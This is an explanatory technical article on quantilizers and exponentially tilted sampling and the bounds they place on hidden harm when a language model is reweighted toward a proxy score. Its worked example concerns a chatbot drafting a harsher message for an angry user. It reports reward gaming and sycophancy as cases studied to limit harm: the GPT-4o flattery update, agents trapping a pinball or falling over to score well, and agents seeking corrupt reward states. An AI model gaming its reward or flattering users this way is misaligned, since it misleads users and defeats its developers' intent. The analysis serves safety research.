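# Quantilizer harm bounds and the guarantees of exponentially tilted sampling

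## Reweighting a trusted model, and how harm is bounded

A language model assigns a probability to each possible reply to a prompt. Developers improve the model's output by scoring replies and shifting probability toward high-scoring ones, either through further training or by sampling several replies and choosing among them. No score measures everything people care about, so this can also make a harmful reply more likely if it scores well.

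Quantilization and exponential tilting are two ways to reweight a model's replies toward higher scores. A quantilizer samples from the best-scoring fraction q of what the original model would produce. Exponential tilting multiplies the probability of every reply by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in 2015 with the guarantee that, for any kind of harm, the average is at most 1/q times the original model's. Tilting is more familiar in practice because it is the idealized result of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots on people's preferences, but its guarantee is harder to state.

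### Five replies to one question

Suppose a man has written an angry message to his sister and asks a chatbot what to do with it. The chatbot has five possible replies. It usually gives a vague answer or generic tips. Sometimes it suggests waiting a day, and less often it helps him write a calmer version. One time in a hundred, it tells him he is entirely right and drafts a harsher message.

The model's original probabilities over these replies are the *base distribution*, written P₀. People already trust it, at least relative to whatever comes next. The harsh reply has P₀ = 0.01.

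The *proxy reward* r(x) is the score that the developer optimizes. Here it predicts how much the user will like reply x. It ranges from 0 for the vague answer to 4 for the harsh one, because people enjoy hearing that they are right. The *hidden cost* c(x) is a harm of zero or more that the proxy reward leaves out and the developer cannot write down. Suppose the harsh reply does 100 units of damage to the family and the others do none. The base distribution's average hidden cost is then 0.01 × 100 = 1.

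A real example of such a score comes from OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users who tried the model in tests seemed to like it, but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy. A few expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

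*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to the sister example across 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The study looked for conversations that risked giving users false beliefs, or leading them to judge or act against their own values. Even the most common severe form appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users sent messages the AI had drafted and later regretted it. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those flagged as moderate or severe received thumbs-up at a rate above the baseline, so selecting for thumbs-up, the most obvious score, would slightly favor them.

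### What the two rules do to the probabilities

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 ranks the replies by proxy reward, keeps the top 10% of the base distribution's probability, and scales what is left up to a total of one. Exponential tilting multiplies each base probability by exp(β r(x)) and renormalizes:

P(x) = P₀(x) · exp(β r(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ P₀(x) · exp(β r(x)).

The number β sets how strongly the rule reweights the trusted model, and Z, the *normalizer*, makes the new probabilities sum to one. In the example, Z is about 5.05 when β = 1.

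| Reply | Proxy reward | Hidden cost | Base probability | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Ratio to base | Tilted, β = 1 | Ratio to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague answer | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.079 | 0.20 |
| Generic tips | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.162 | 0.54 |
| Suggests waiting a day | 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.293 | 1.46 |
| Helps write a calmer version | 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.358 | 3.98 |
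| Drafts a harsher version | 4 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.108 | 10.8 |

The quantilizer discards three of the replies and keeps the other two in their original proportion, nine to one. Tilting keeps all five replies but changes their proportions. The harsh reply, which was a ninth as likely as the calm rewrite, becomes nearly a third as likely because its score is one point higher. Both rules raise the average proxy reward, from 1.01 to 3.10 for the quantilizer and 2.25 for the tilt. They also raise the average hidden cost, from 1 to 10 for the quantilizer and 10.8 for the tilt.

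The two "ratio to base" columns give the *density ratio* P(x)/P₀(x), which is how many times as likely a reply is after reweighting as before. The largest entry in each column is the *worst-case ratio* M, which is 10 for the quantilizer and 10.8 for the tilt.

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, another summary of the same column, is the average logarithm of the density ratio over replies drawn from the new distribution. Every reply the quantilizer can give has a ratio of 10, so its KL divergence is ln 10 = 2.30. Most of the tilted distribution's replies have much smaller ratios, and its KL divergence is only 0.64.

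Tilting has a special place in machine learning because of the KL divergence. RLHF in its usual form looks for the distribution Q that maximizes average reward minus a penalty for leaving the base:

E_Q[r] − (1/β) · KL(Q‖P₀).

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) states that the tilted distribution is the only solution. A short proof follows the lines of *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026). Writing out KL(Q‖P) for the tilted distribution P and rearranging shows that the objective equals (1/β) · (ln Z − KL(Q‖P)). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice is Q = P. In the table, with β = 1, the tilted distribution has the highest objective at 1.62, compared with 1.01 for the base distribution and 0.80 for the quantilizer.

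The quantilizer does worse in that comparison because it maximizes proxy reward for a given cap on the density ratio, while tilting maximizes it for a given KL divergence. Actual training only approximates the tilted distribution, and Dandapanthula and colleagues call the exact form a simplifying assumption.

### Why the largest ratio matters

Expected hidden cost is a sum, over all outputs, of probability times cost. Rewrite each new probability as the density ratio times the base probability, and replace every ratio by the largest one:

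Σ P(x) c(x) = Σ [P(x)/P₀(x)] · P₀(x) c(x) ≤ M · Σ P₀(x) c(x).

If no output becomes more than M times as likely as it was under the trusted model, the expected hidden cost can grow by at most a factor of M. This bound holds even if nobody knows what c is or which outputs it falls on.

For a particular harm the bound may be very loose. Move the 100 units of damage from the harsh reply to the vague one, and tilting cuts the average cost from 40 to about 8, while the quantilizer cuts it to zero. But the developer doesn't know where the harm sits, and the bound has to cover the worst placement, in which all of it falls on the output with the largest ratio. In the table it does, and the costs of 10 and 10.8 match the two values of M exactly. (The next section proves that a guarantee of this kind requires a cap on the ratio.)

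The worst placement is also fairly natural. An output with base probability p can become at most 1/p times likelier, since no probability exceeds one. The vague answer, at 40%, can become at most 2.5 times likelier. Only outputs that are rare under the base distribution can have very large ratios, and these are the outputs on which a learned score has had the least training data. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) assumes that a reward model is accurate only on typical outputs of the base model, because those are what its training data contain. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) traces the failures of choosing the best of many samples to reward-model errors in the tail of the distribution. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same problem in training,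 where strong optimization moves a model into regions that its evaluator's data barely covered.

A small KL divergence can't, in general, serve in place of a small M. Suppose an output's base probability of one in a million is raised to 1%, and all other probabilities shrink in proportion. The KL divergence is about 0.08, far below either value in the example, because only one sample in a hundred contributes a large logarithm. But the density ratio of that output is 10,000, so if the hidden cost is concentrated there, the expected cost grows 10,000-fold. A small M does guarantee a small KL divergence, because the KL divergence is an average of logarithms that are each at most ln M.

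Huang and colleagues use a quantity between the two, the average density ratio under the new distribution, which they call coverage. It is 3.1 for the tilted distribution in the table. Coverage also bounds harm, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, but this bound requires the base average of c², and so some knowledge of how extreme the harm can get, while only M gives a bound from the average of c alone.

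### A relative bound needs a good base

The inequality compares the new distribution with the old one but doesn't measure how harmful the old one was. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the institute's summary of Taylor's work, says the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. It adds that the method "depends strongly" on the choice of base distribution.

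If a base model gives a harmful reply once in a thousand replies, a rule with M = 10 gives one at most once in a hundred. With M = 1,000 the ceiling is 100%, which is no guarantee. If the base model gives a harmful reply one time in five, the ceiling already reaches 100% at M = 5.

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) makes this dependence an explicit assumption. A teacher may leave things out of the stated reward, but the teacher's own demonstrations must lose at most k on average through those omissions. A quantilizer's unrecorded loss is then at most k/q. Because k is the average of a quantity nobody can write down, confidence in it has to come from experience with the base model. The inequality extends that assurance to the new distribution, weakened by a factor of M. These factors multiply when reweighting is repeated. If a developer reweights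 a model tenfold, adopts the result as the new base and reweights tenfold again, the final model's expected loss is only guaranteed to be at most a hundred times the original's.

The bound also requires that the hidden harm is never negative. Suppose the score overlooks benefits as well as harms, and the two average to zero under the base distribution. A rule that makes only the harmful outputs ten times likelier raises the average harm above zero, but the bound is ten times the base average, which is still zero, so the bound fails. Carey proved that when the unrecorded part of the reward can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, copying the demonstrations exactly is the only strategy with any guarantee. Assuming that the overlooked effects are only harmful seems reasonable to me for a chatbot's replies, if "harm" means something like bad advice or deception, but it is harder to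 defend for actions that can have large benefits as well as large harms.

### Two meanings of β

Authors in this field use β in two opposite senses. Dandapanthula and colleagues multiply the reward by β, as in the formula above, so a larger β means a stronger tilt. Dymetman uses β as the weight on the KL penalty, which makes the optimum proportional to P₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β), so a larger β means a weaker tilt. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) uses the second sense, the common one in work on RLHF, and calls β a temperature.

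The word "temperature" can refer to a parameter that multiplies the reward or one that divides it. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) also calls β a temperature, but multiplies the reward by it. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) uses λ instead of β and divides the reward by it.

Confusing the KL weight with the tilt strength is a serious mistake. A KL weight of 0.1 corresponds to a tilt strength of 10, at which one extra point of reward makes an output about 22,000 times as likely relative to other outputs. At a tilt strength of 0.1, the same point makes it about 1.1 times as likely. From here on, β means the tilt strength, also known as the *inverse temperature*, and a KL weight w from another paper converts to β = 1/w.

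### From β to M

Choosing q for a quantilizer fixes the cap of 1/q, but choosing β for a tilted distribution does not fix M, which also depends on the rewards and the base distribution. In the example, β = 1 gave M = 10.8. If we add a sixth reply with a base probability of one in a million and a proxy reward of 10, the normalizer rises only from 5.05 to 5.07, and the other five replies keep almost the same probabilities. But the new reply is about 4,300 times likelier than under the base distribution, so M rises from 10.8 to about 4,300 with β unchanged. A higher score on an even rarer reply would raise M further.

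## The quantilizer: no output more than 1/q times likelier

A quantilizer keeps M at or below 1/q for every reward function and base distribution. Taylor first described the rule in September 2015, according to *Quantilization*, an index of posts on the online forum LessWrong. A paper followed in 2016 at the AAAI workshop *AI, Ethics, and Society*.

### The exact rule

"Sample from the top 10%" is ambiguous when the cutoff falls inside one output's probability, or on several outputs with the same score. Taylor's definition covers both situations. For an output x, let A be the base probability of everything that scores higher than x, and let T be the base probability of everything that scores exactly the same as x, including x itself. A quantilizer returns x with probability

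- P₀(x)/q, if A + T ≤ q;
- 0, if A ≥ q;
- (P₀(x)/q) · (q − A)/T, otherwise.

The last line is for outputs at the threshold. They share the leftover probability in proportion to their base probabilities.

With q = 0.2, the quantilizer samples from the top-scoring 0.20 of base probability. Among the five replies to the man with the angry message, the harsh reply and the calm rewrite use up 0.10 of this. The advice to wait a day has a base probability of 0.20, so only half of it fits in the remaining 0.10. The new probabilities of these three replies are 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50, and their density ratios are 5, 5 and 2.5. If the advice to wait came in two wordings with the same score and base probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05, the wordings would get 0.375 and 0.125. Carey instead puts tied outputs in an arbitrary order, which gives the same average score and the same cap.

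At q = 1, the rule returns the base distribution unchanged. As q shrinks toward zero, it approaches a maximizer restricted to outputs the base can produce.

In the threshold case (q − A)/T is less than one, so no density ratio ever exceeds 1/q. The inequality from the previous section then gives, for every non-negative cost c,

E_P[c] ≤ (1/q) · E_P₀[c].

### Why nothing weaker than the cap will do

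Suppose a rule P satisfies this inequality for every non-negative cost. For any output y that the base can produce, consider a cost of 1/P₀(y) on y and zero on everything else. Its average is 1 under the base and P(y)/P₀(y) under P, so the inequality implies that P(y)/P₀(y) is at most 1/q for every such y.

A rule that sometimes returns an output the base never produces has no guarantee, because a cost that falls only on that output averages zero under the base but can have an arbitrarily large average under P.

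This matters most when outputs are continuous, like the forces on a robot's joints. Each exact action then has base probability zero, so a rule that always returns one exact action breaks the cap. Carey points out that this rules out any algorithm that scores actions on a weighted mix of reward and resemblance to human demonstrations and then picks the highest-scoring one. Exponential tilting avoids this problem because its KL penalty applies to the whole distribution and the optimum stays spread out. But it can still break the cap through a single output, as in the earlier example, where the harsh reply alone exceeded a tenfold limit.

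### The most proxy reward a cap allows

Many rules obey a cap of 1/q, and the base distribution itself is one of them. The quantilizer has the highest average proxy reward of them all. To see why, let Q be the quantilizer, P any other rule with no ratio above 1/q, and t the score at the threshold. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so subtracting t from every score changes nothing:

E_Q[r] − E_P[r] = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) · (r(x) − t).

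For an output that scores above t, Q(x) equals its maximum, P₀(x)/q, so Q(x) − P(x) is zero or positive, and so is the product. For an output that scores below t, Q(x) is zero, so both factors are zero or negative and their product is again zero or positive. Outputs at the threshold contribute nothing. The sum therefore can't be negative, so P's expected score can't exceed Q's.

The tilted distribution in the earlier table has an average proxy reward of 2.25 and a worst-case ratio of 10.8. A quantilizer with the same worst-case ratio (q = 1/10.8, or about 0.092) has an average proxy reward of 3.11. If a developer knows only that the hidden cost is non-negative and has a tolerable average under the base distribution, tilting gives up proxy reward without improving the guarantee.

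### The same rule as the answer to an adversary

Taylor also derived the quantilizer by treating the score r(x) as a possible overestimate of an output's true value, r(x) − c(x). The developer assumes only that the overestimate c averages at most k under the base distribution. The developer commits to a rule P, and then an adversary who has seen P chooses c.

The adversary has a budget of k to allocate across outputs. Each unit allocated to output x adds P(x)/P₀(x) to the expected harm, so the adversary puts the whole budget on the output with the largest ratio, M. The developer is then guaranteed a value of E_P[r] − k·M. For any given M, a quantilizer maximizes E_P[r], so the developer's best reply is a quantilizer, and only q remains to be chosen.

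That depends on k. With the five replies, and the hidden cost in the same units as the score, the best choices are these:

| Average overestimate k | Best q | Average proxy reward | Largest expected cost, k/q | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.10 | 1.00 | 2.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.68 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.68 | 1.67 | 0.02 |

At k = 0.005, the developer should take the top-scoring reply. At k = 1.2, the guaranteed value is negative for every q, so if silence is worth zero, it is better for the chatbot not to answer.

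A simple stopping rule produces the whole table. The pool starts with the best-scoring outputs and grows as long as the next output scores above the current guaranteed value. With k = 0.1, the guarantee is 2.10 once the pool contains the harsh reply and the calm rewrite. The advice to wait scores only 2, so adding it would lower the guarantee.

In practice, nobody can measure k directly. Choosing q means assessing what counts as "good enough". *MONA* (2025), a paper on AI agents that exploit their reward over several steps, lists quantilization among the possible remedies but cites the difficulty of this assessment as its shortcoming.

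### Only the ranking of the scores enters

The definition uses scores only to rank outputs. Multiplying every score by a hundred therefore doesn't change the quantilizer, and neither does replacing the scores with their logarithms when they are all positive.

Raising an outlier's score doesn't make a quantilizer more likely to return it, either. The previous section added a sixth reply with a base probability of one in a million and a score of 10. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 returns that reply once in 100,000 times, whether its score is 10, 1,000 or infinite. By contrast, tilting with β = 1 returns it about 0.4% of the time at a score of 10 and about 99% of the time at a score of 20.

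Once q is fixed, the bound holds for any scores, even when the ranking is badly wrong, although the outputs may then be useless. Choosing the best q against an adversary does depend on the scale of the scores, because that calculation compares them with k. Whether the top fraction contains anything good when scoring errors are heavy-tailed is a separate question.

The drawback is that a quantilizer ignores how much better one output is than another. If a reply that would save someone's life and a reply that is slightly more polite than average both rank in the top q fraction, both become 1/q times likelier.

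*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models an agent whose values match people's in all but a small fraction of the possible states of the world. If people regard no state as perfect, one misvalued state is enough for unlimited optimization to end in the worst outcome. In the paper's example, two switches at a railway junction control two trains. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting causes a crash. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1.0, so a maximizer with these values crashes the trains.

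Cross and colleagues write that such results motivate designs like quantilizers, but their junction is too small for a quantilizer to help. If the base picks settings at random and q = 0.5, the quantilizer picks at random between the crash and the best setting, for an average value of 0.45, which is lower than the 0.5 from flipping the switches at random. A yard with 20 switches has about a million settings. If the agent misjudges one of them, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks it about once in 10,000 times.

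### When the score also misses benefits

All of this assumes that hidden effects are never good. Carey worked out what happens to the guarantee as that assumption weakens.

Suppose that an output can have hidden benefits of up to b as well as hidden harms, and that under the base distribution the net hidden loss averages at most k. The quantity b plus the hidden loss is never negative, so the usual bound applies to it. Its base average is at most k + b, its average under the quantilizer is at most (k + b)/q, and subtracting b again leaves

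expected hidden loss ≤ k/q + b · (1 − q)/q.

The second term can dominate. If half of all ordinary actions do 50 units of harm and the other half do 50 units of good, they break even on average and k = 0. With q = 0.5, the formula still allows an expected loss of 50, and the quantilizer loses exactly that much if its score ranks the harmful half higher. Ordinary quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value, which MIRI lists among their known weaknesses.

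Now suppose the harms have a limit L and the benefits have none. Quantilizing then loses its advantage altogether. Always taking the top-scoring output guarantees its score minus L, copying the base guarantees the base's average score minus k, and Carey proved that no rule can guarantee more than the better of those two. The adversary puts the full harm on outputs that the rule favors and balances the budget with large benefits on outputs that the rule neglects. In the running example, if no reply could do more than 2 units of hidden harm, always sending the harsh reply would guarantee a value of 2, while copying the base could guarantee at most 1.01. (With no limit in either direction, only copying the base has a guarantee, as the previous section noted.)

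### How rare a catastrophe has to be

If catastrophic outputs have a total base probability of p and the score ranks them at the top, the quantilizer returns one with probability p/q, or with certainty once p reaches q. In the running example, the man always gets the harsh reply when q = 0.01.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with agents that are part of the world they act on, compares the base distribution to a large heap of apples with a single rotten one. An apple picked at random is very likely safe, even if nobody has checked it. Picking at random from only the best-looking apples can be riskier, because the rotten one may be among them. In a heap of 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks from the best-looking 100, which raises the chance of a rotten apple from one in 10,000 to as much as one in 100.

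The 1/q cap limits how much a quantilizer can achieve. Suppose people succeed at a task once in s attempts and cause a disaster once in d attempts. To succeed reliably, the quantilizer needs a q of about 1/s, and the chance of a disaster may then be as high as s/d. If people succeed once in a hundred attempts and cause a disaster once in a million, the bound is one in 10,000. If success is as rare as disaster, the bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing.

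*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) derives a guarantee of this kind for an agent that sees false rewards in some states. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent first explores every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. Suppose 0.1% of states are corrupt, with a true reward of zero in the worst case. The best threshold is then about 0.968, and under the paper's assumptions at least 3.2% of states pass it. Even if every corrupt state passes, the agent picks one at most 3.2% of the time, so its average true reward is at least 0.968 × 0.968, about 0.06 short of the maximum. Under the same conditions, agents that simply pursue the highest observed reward can lose nearly all the true reward.

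The same paper compares the quantilizing agent with softmax selection, which weights actions exponentially by their value and so amounts to tilting a uniform distribution over actions. In the example, one action leads to a good state with a reward just under 1, and many others lead to a corrupt state that displays a reward of 1 but is really worth 0. Softmax ends up in the corrupt state almost every time, and the quantilizing agent only half the time. The comparison overstates the benefit of quantilizing, because the agent's advantage comes from its better base distribution. It samples evenly over the two *states*, while softmax samples over the *actions*. A quantilizer that started from the same uniform distribution over actions would do as badly as softmax, because nearly all of that distribution leads to the corrupt state.

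An old worry about agents that aim for "good enough" is that they might find it convenient to build a maximizer and let it do the work. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is bizarre under its base distribution. This doesn't settle a related point in *Embedded Agency*, that a quantilizing agent that improves itself or builds successors has no special reason to make them quantilizers too. If the base consists of what software engineers do, writing an ordinary optimizer is not bizarre, and the bound gives little protection.

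### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in three simple video-game environments with altered rewards. Carey ranked human demonstrations of each game by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction q. For comparison, another network imitated all the demonstrations, and a reinforcement learning agent maximized the proxy reward directly.

| Game | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True performance | What the reinforcement learner did | Quantilizers compared with plain imitation |
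|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Finishing quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean at the ankle | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise about the same |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

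In all three games, the reinforcement learner scored well on the proxy but badly on true performance, and the quantilizers beat it. They clearly beat plain imitation only once. Carey had expected the win in Hopper, where the demonstrations that leaned forward the most also tended to be better.

The results don't follow the theory closely. The guarantee applies only in Video Pinball, because it is the only one of the three games in which the hidden effect is never positive, and the quantilizers did slightly worse than imitation there. They did best in Hopper, where they had no guarantee.

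Small samples may explain part of this. The top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games, and Carey ran each setting with only five random seeds. The paper's methods also give a range for q of 0.125 to 0.5, while its results go down to 0.01. In addition, a network that imitates a few demonstrations isn't exactly a quantilizer. It can produce behavior that none of the players showed, and nothing caps how much likelier that behavior becomes. Carey acknowledges that the trained networks differ from the ideal rule in this way.

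So the experiments are decent evidence that imitating the better demonstrations avoids the crudest forms of gaming, but weak evidence about the bound itself. With a language model, a developer can approximate a quantilizer by drawing n replies and keeping a high-scoring one. As of December 2024, LessWrong still described the quantilizer as "more of a theoretical tool" than a design anyone could build, which is too pessimistic for language models.

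### Is a quantilizer only a maximizer with few bits?

In a November 2021 LessWrong post, the user itaibn0 equates a quantilizer with an optimizer that has a bounded amount of output. The user argues that a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ scores about as well, on any goal, as a perfect maximizer whose choice must fit in n bits. A q of 0.01 corresponds to 6.6 bits, and a q of one in a million corresponds to 20 bits.

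A quantilizer with a q of about 2⁻ⁿ does roughly as well as a maximizer limited to strategies about n bits long. Suppose the base distribution generates strategies like randomly typed computer programs, so that an n-bit strategy has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. The best n-bit strategy then takes up about 2⁻ⁿ of the base, and a quantilizer with a q of that size must return it or something that scores at least as well. Conversely, a pseudorandom generator can produce a long list of samples from the base. A strategy from the top 2⁻ⁿ should appear within roughly the first 2ⁿ entries, and specifying its position takes about n bits. A maximizer with n bits, plus a constant number to specify the generator, can therefore match the quantilizer.

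If that is right, a quantilizer is a powerful optimizer whose output is restricted to a narrow channel. Safety researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and found it unsatisfactory, so the post judged quantilizers a failure.

For a base of random programs, the objection seems correct. A catastrophe that takes n bits to describe has a base probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, which equals q, so the quantilizer may bring it about with certainty. But the bound is useful only if the base can be trusted, and nobody has a reason to trust random programs.

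With a base that imitates people, a short description no longer implies a high probability. A humanoid robot that is supposed to make coffee will almost always twitch on the floor if its motor signals are random, and q would have to be astronomically small before it made any coffee. If people instead steer the robot by joystick and succeed half the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 picks from the best quarter of their attempts. This adds only two bits of selection and makes any accident at most four times likelier than with a person at the controls.

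The narrow-channel picture also helps explain why the bound holds. Suppose a maximizer sees 2ⁿ fresh samples from the base and uses its n bits to pick one. Each sample has probability P₀(x) of being x, so the maximizer returns x with probability at most 2ⁿ · P₀(x), however clever or hostile it is. The samples must be fresh because, if the list were fixed in advance, the maximizer would return the same entry every time, and the base may almost never produce that entry.

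The objection remains valid as a limit on usefulness. Twenty bits of selection over human behavior can't reliably produce something people would do once in a trillion attempts, whether it is a disaster or a cure for a disease.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives some reason to think that limited selection is still worth having. In its model, an agent that fully optimizes a fixed objective over outcomes ends in catastrophe unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about what its designer wants. The paper also proves that for any budget of such information, however small, some objective within that budget, combined with some limited degree of optimization, beats the best the designer could do without information. This requires only that some of the designer's uninformed options turn out better than others. The theorem's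 bits measure information about the designer's wishes, unlike those in the forum argument, which measure how hard the agent selects. The agent's selection is limited by a KL penalty, so it uses exponential tilting. The theorem shows that a suitable strength exists but doesn't give a way to find it.

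## Exponential tilting with a bounded reward

If the proxy reward has a maximum, an exact formula gives the worst-case ratio M for any β. M depends on how the base distribution's scores are spread below that maximum.

### The exact worst-case ratio

Under the tilted distribution, output x has a density ratio of exp(β r(x))/Z. Since Z is the same for every output, the ratio is largest where the score is highest. Writing r_max for the highest score that the base can produce,

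M = exp(β · r_max) / Z.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* uses the same expression for rewards between 0 and 1. Dymetman notes that Z is finite whenever the reward is bounded above. The tilted distribution therefore exists for every β.

The *effective q* is 1/M, the q of the quantilizer with the same worst-case ratio. Dividing Z by exp(β · r_max) gives

effective q = E₀[exp(−β (r_max − r))],

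where E₀ is an average over the base distribution. An output with the highest score adds its full base probability to this average. An output that scores 1/β lower adds 37% of its base probability, and one that scores 5/β lower adds less than 1%. The effective q is therefore roughly the fraction of the base that scores within 1/β of the top.

Rejection sampling is a standard way to draw from a reweighted distribution. Here, it draws an output from the base, keeps it with probability exp(−β(r_max − r(x))), and otherwise discards it and draws again. The kept outputs follow the tilted distribution exactly. The effective q is the fraction of draws kept, and M is the average number of draws per kept output. A quantilizer can use the same procedure, except that it keeps every draw from the top fraction q and discards the rest.

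In the example of the man and his angry message, with β = 1, the five replies, from the vague answer to the harsh one, add 0.007, 0.015, 0.027, 0.033 and 0.010 to the effective q. The total is 0.092, which matches the worst-case ratio of 10.8 found earlier.

M never falls as β rises, because ln M grows at a rate equal to the gap between r_max and the tilted distribution's average reward. A developer can therefore search for the β that gives a particular cap. In the running example, a cap of 10 requires a β of about 0.96. The average proxy reward is then 2.20, compared with 3.10 for the quantilizer with the same cap.

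### Three ceilings on M

The exact formula requires the whole distribution of base scores. With less information, a developer can still put a ceiling on M.

Suppose the developer knows only the range R, the difference between the highest and lowest scores. No output is more than R below the top, so every term in the average for the effective q is at least exp(−βR), and

M ≤ exp(βR).

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) gives this ceiling for rewards between −B and B, where R = 2B. The same argument shows that no output's probability shrinks by more than a factor of exp(βR). A tilt with a bounded reward therefore gives nonzero probability to exactly the outputs that the base does.

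If the developer also knows the base's average score, Jensen's inequality gives a better ceiling. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so

M ≤ exp(β (r_max − mean reward)).

The last ceiling uses only the outputs that share the top score. They add their full base probability to the effective q, and the other outputs can't subtract from it, so

M ≤ 1/P₀(best outputs).

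Here are all three for the five replies, where the range is 4, the mean is 1.01 and the best reply has a base probability of 0.01:

| β | Exact M | Ceiling from the range | Ceiling from the mean | Ceiling from the best outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.34 | 1.49 | 1.35 | 100 |
| 1 | 10.8 | 54.6 | 19.9 | 100 |
| 5 | 94.2 | 485 million | 3.1 million | 100 |

The ceiling from the mean is nearly exact when β times the spread of the base's scores is small, because Jensen's inequality is close to an equality when the numbers being averaged are close together.

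When β is large, M is close to the ceiling set by the best outputs. Aminian and colleagues point out that as β grows without limit, the tilted distribution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, so M approaches its ceiling of 1/P₀(best outputs). For free-form text, this ceiling is usually too high to be useful, since any particular long reply has a tiny base probability. It is useful when many outputs share the top score, as when the score depends only on whether a program passes its tests.

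The ceiling from the range is nearly exact only in the worst case for that range, when almost all of the base distribution sits at the lowest score and the best outputs are too rare to add much to Z. The advantage of the ceiling is that the developer can use it without knowing anything about the base distribution, and can enforce the range by cutting off scores outside it.

### Two scores with the same range

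Suppose the base's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging exp(βr) over that interval gives Z = (e^β − 1)/β, and so

M = β / (1 − e^(−β)).

At β = 5, M is 5.03, close to that of a quantilizer with q = 0.2. The range ceiling is e⁵, or about 148, and the mean ceiling is 12.2. For larger β the exact M is almost equal to β itself, so it grows in a straight line while the range ceiling grows exponentially. At β = 50, M is 50 and the range ceiling is about 5 × 10²¹. The difference arises because a slice of the base of width 1/β always lies within 1/β of the top. (Tilting by an output's rank instead of its raw score would produce this evenly spread case for nearly any base.)

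Now suppose the score is either 0 or 1, and only one output in a thousand gets a 1. At β = 5,

M = e⁵ / (0.999 + 0.001 · e⁵) ≈ 129.

The range and β are the same as before, but the effective q has fallen from 0.2 to 0.0077. The range ceiling of 148 is now only slightly above M. Tilting raises the share of high-scoring outputs from 0.1% of samples to 12.9%. At β = 10, M is about 957, close to its limit of 1,000.

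With a two-valued score, the tilted distribution is a quantilizer. All the outputs with a score of 0 are tied, so a quantilizer with q = 0.0077 makes the high-scoring outputs 129 times likelier and divides the remaining probability among the others in proportion to the base distribution, exactly as tilting does. For pass-or-fail scores, the two rules therefore differ only in how one number is set, but they produce different distributions when scores take more than two values.

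Very low scores barely weaken the guarantee. If 1% of the base scores −10, perhaps because the judge penalizes gibberish, and the rest is still evenly spread between 0 and 1, M at β = 5 rises only from 5.03 to 5.08. But the range ceiling jumps to e⁵⁵, and the mean ceiling rises to about 21.

### The scale of the score

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the tilted distribution, because it multiplies exp(β r(x)) and Z by the same factor, which cancels. This is convenient because scores that developers fit to human preferences have no natural zero. In the standard model, the odds that people prefer one reply to another are the exponential of the difference in scores. Kang notes that subtracting a constant from every score for a given prompt changes neither these odds nor the tilted distribution.

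Multiplying every score by 10 has the same effect as multiplying β by 10. With scores spread evenly between 0 and 10, a tilt of β = 5 gives M = 50 instead of 5. A reported β therefore means little without the units of the score.

One possible unit for the scores comes from the preference model. If people prefer reply A to reply B about 73% of the time, the fitted scores differ by 1, and a tilt with β = 1 multiplies the base's ratio of A's probability to B's by about 2.7. But if the developer then rescales the scores, for example to fit between 0 and 1, the same β tilts the distribution by a different amount.

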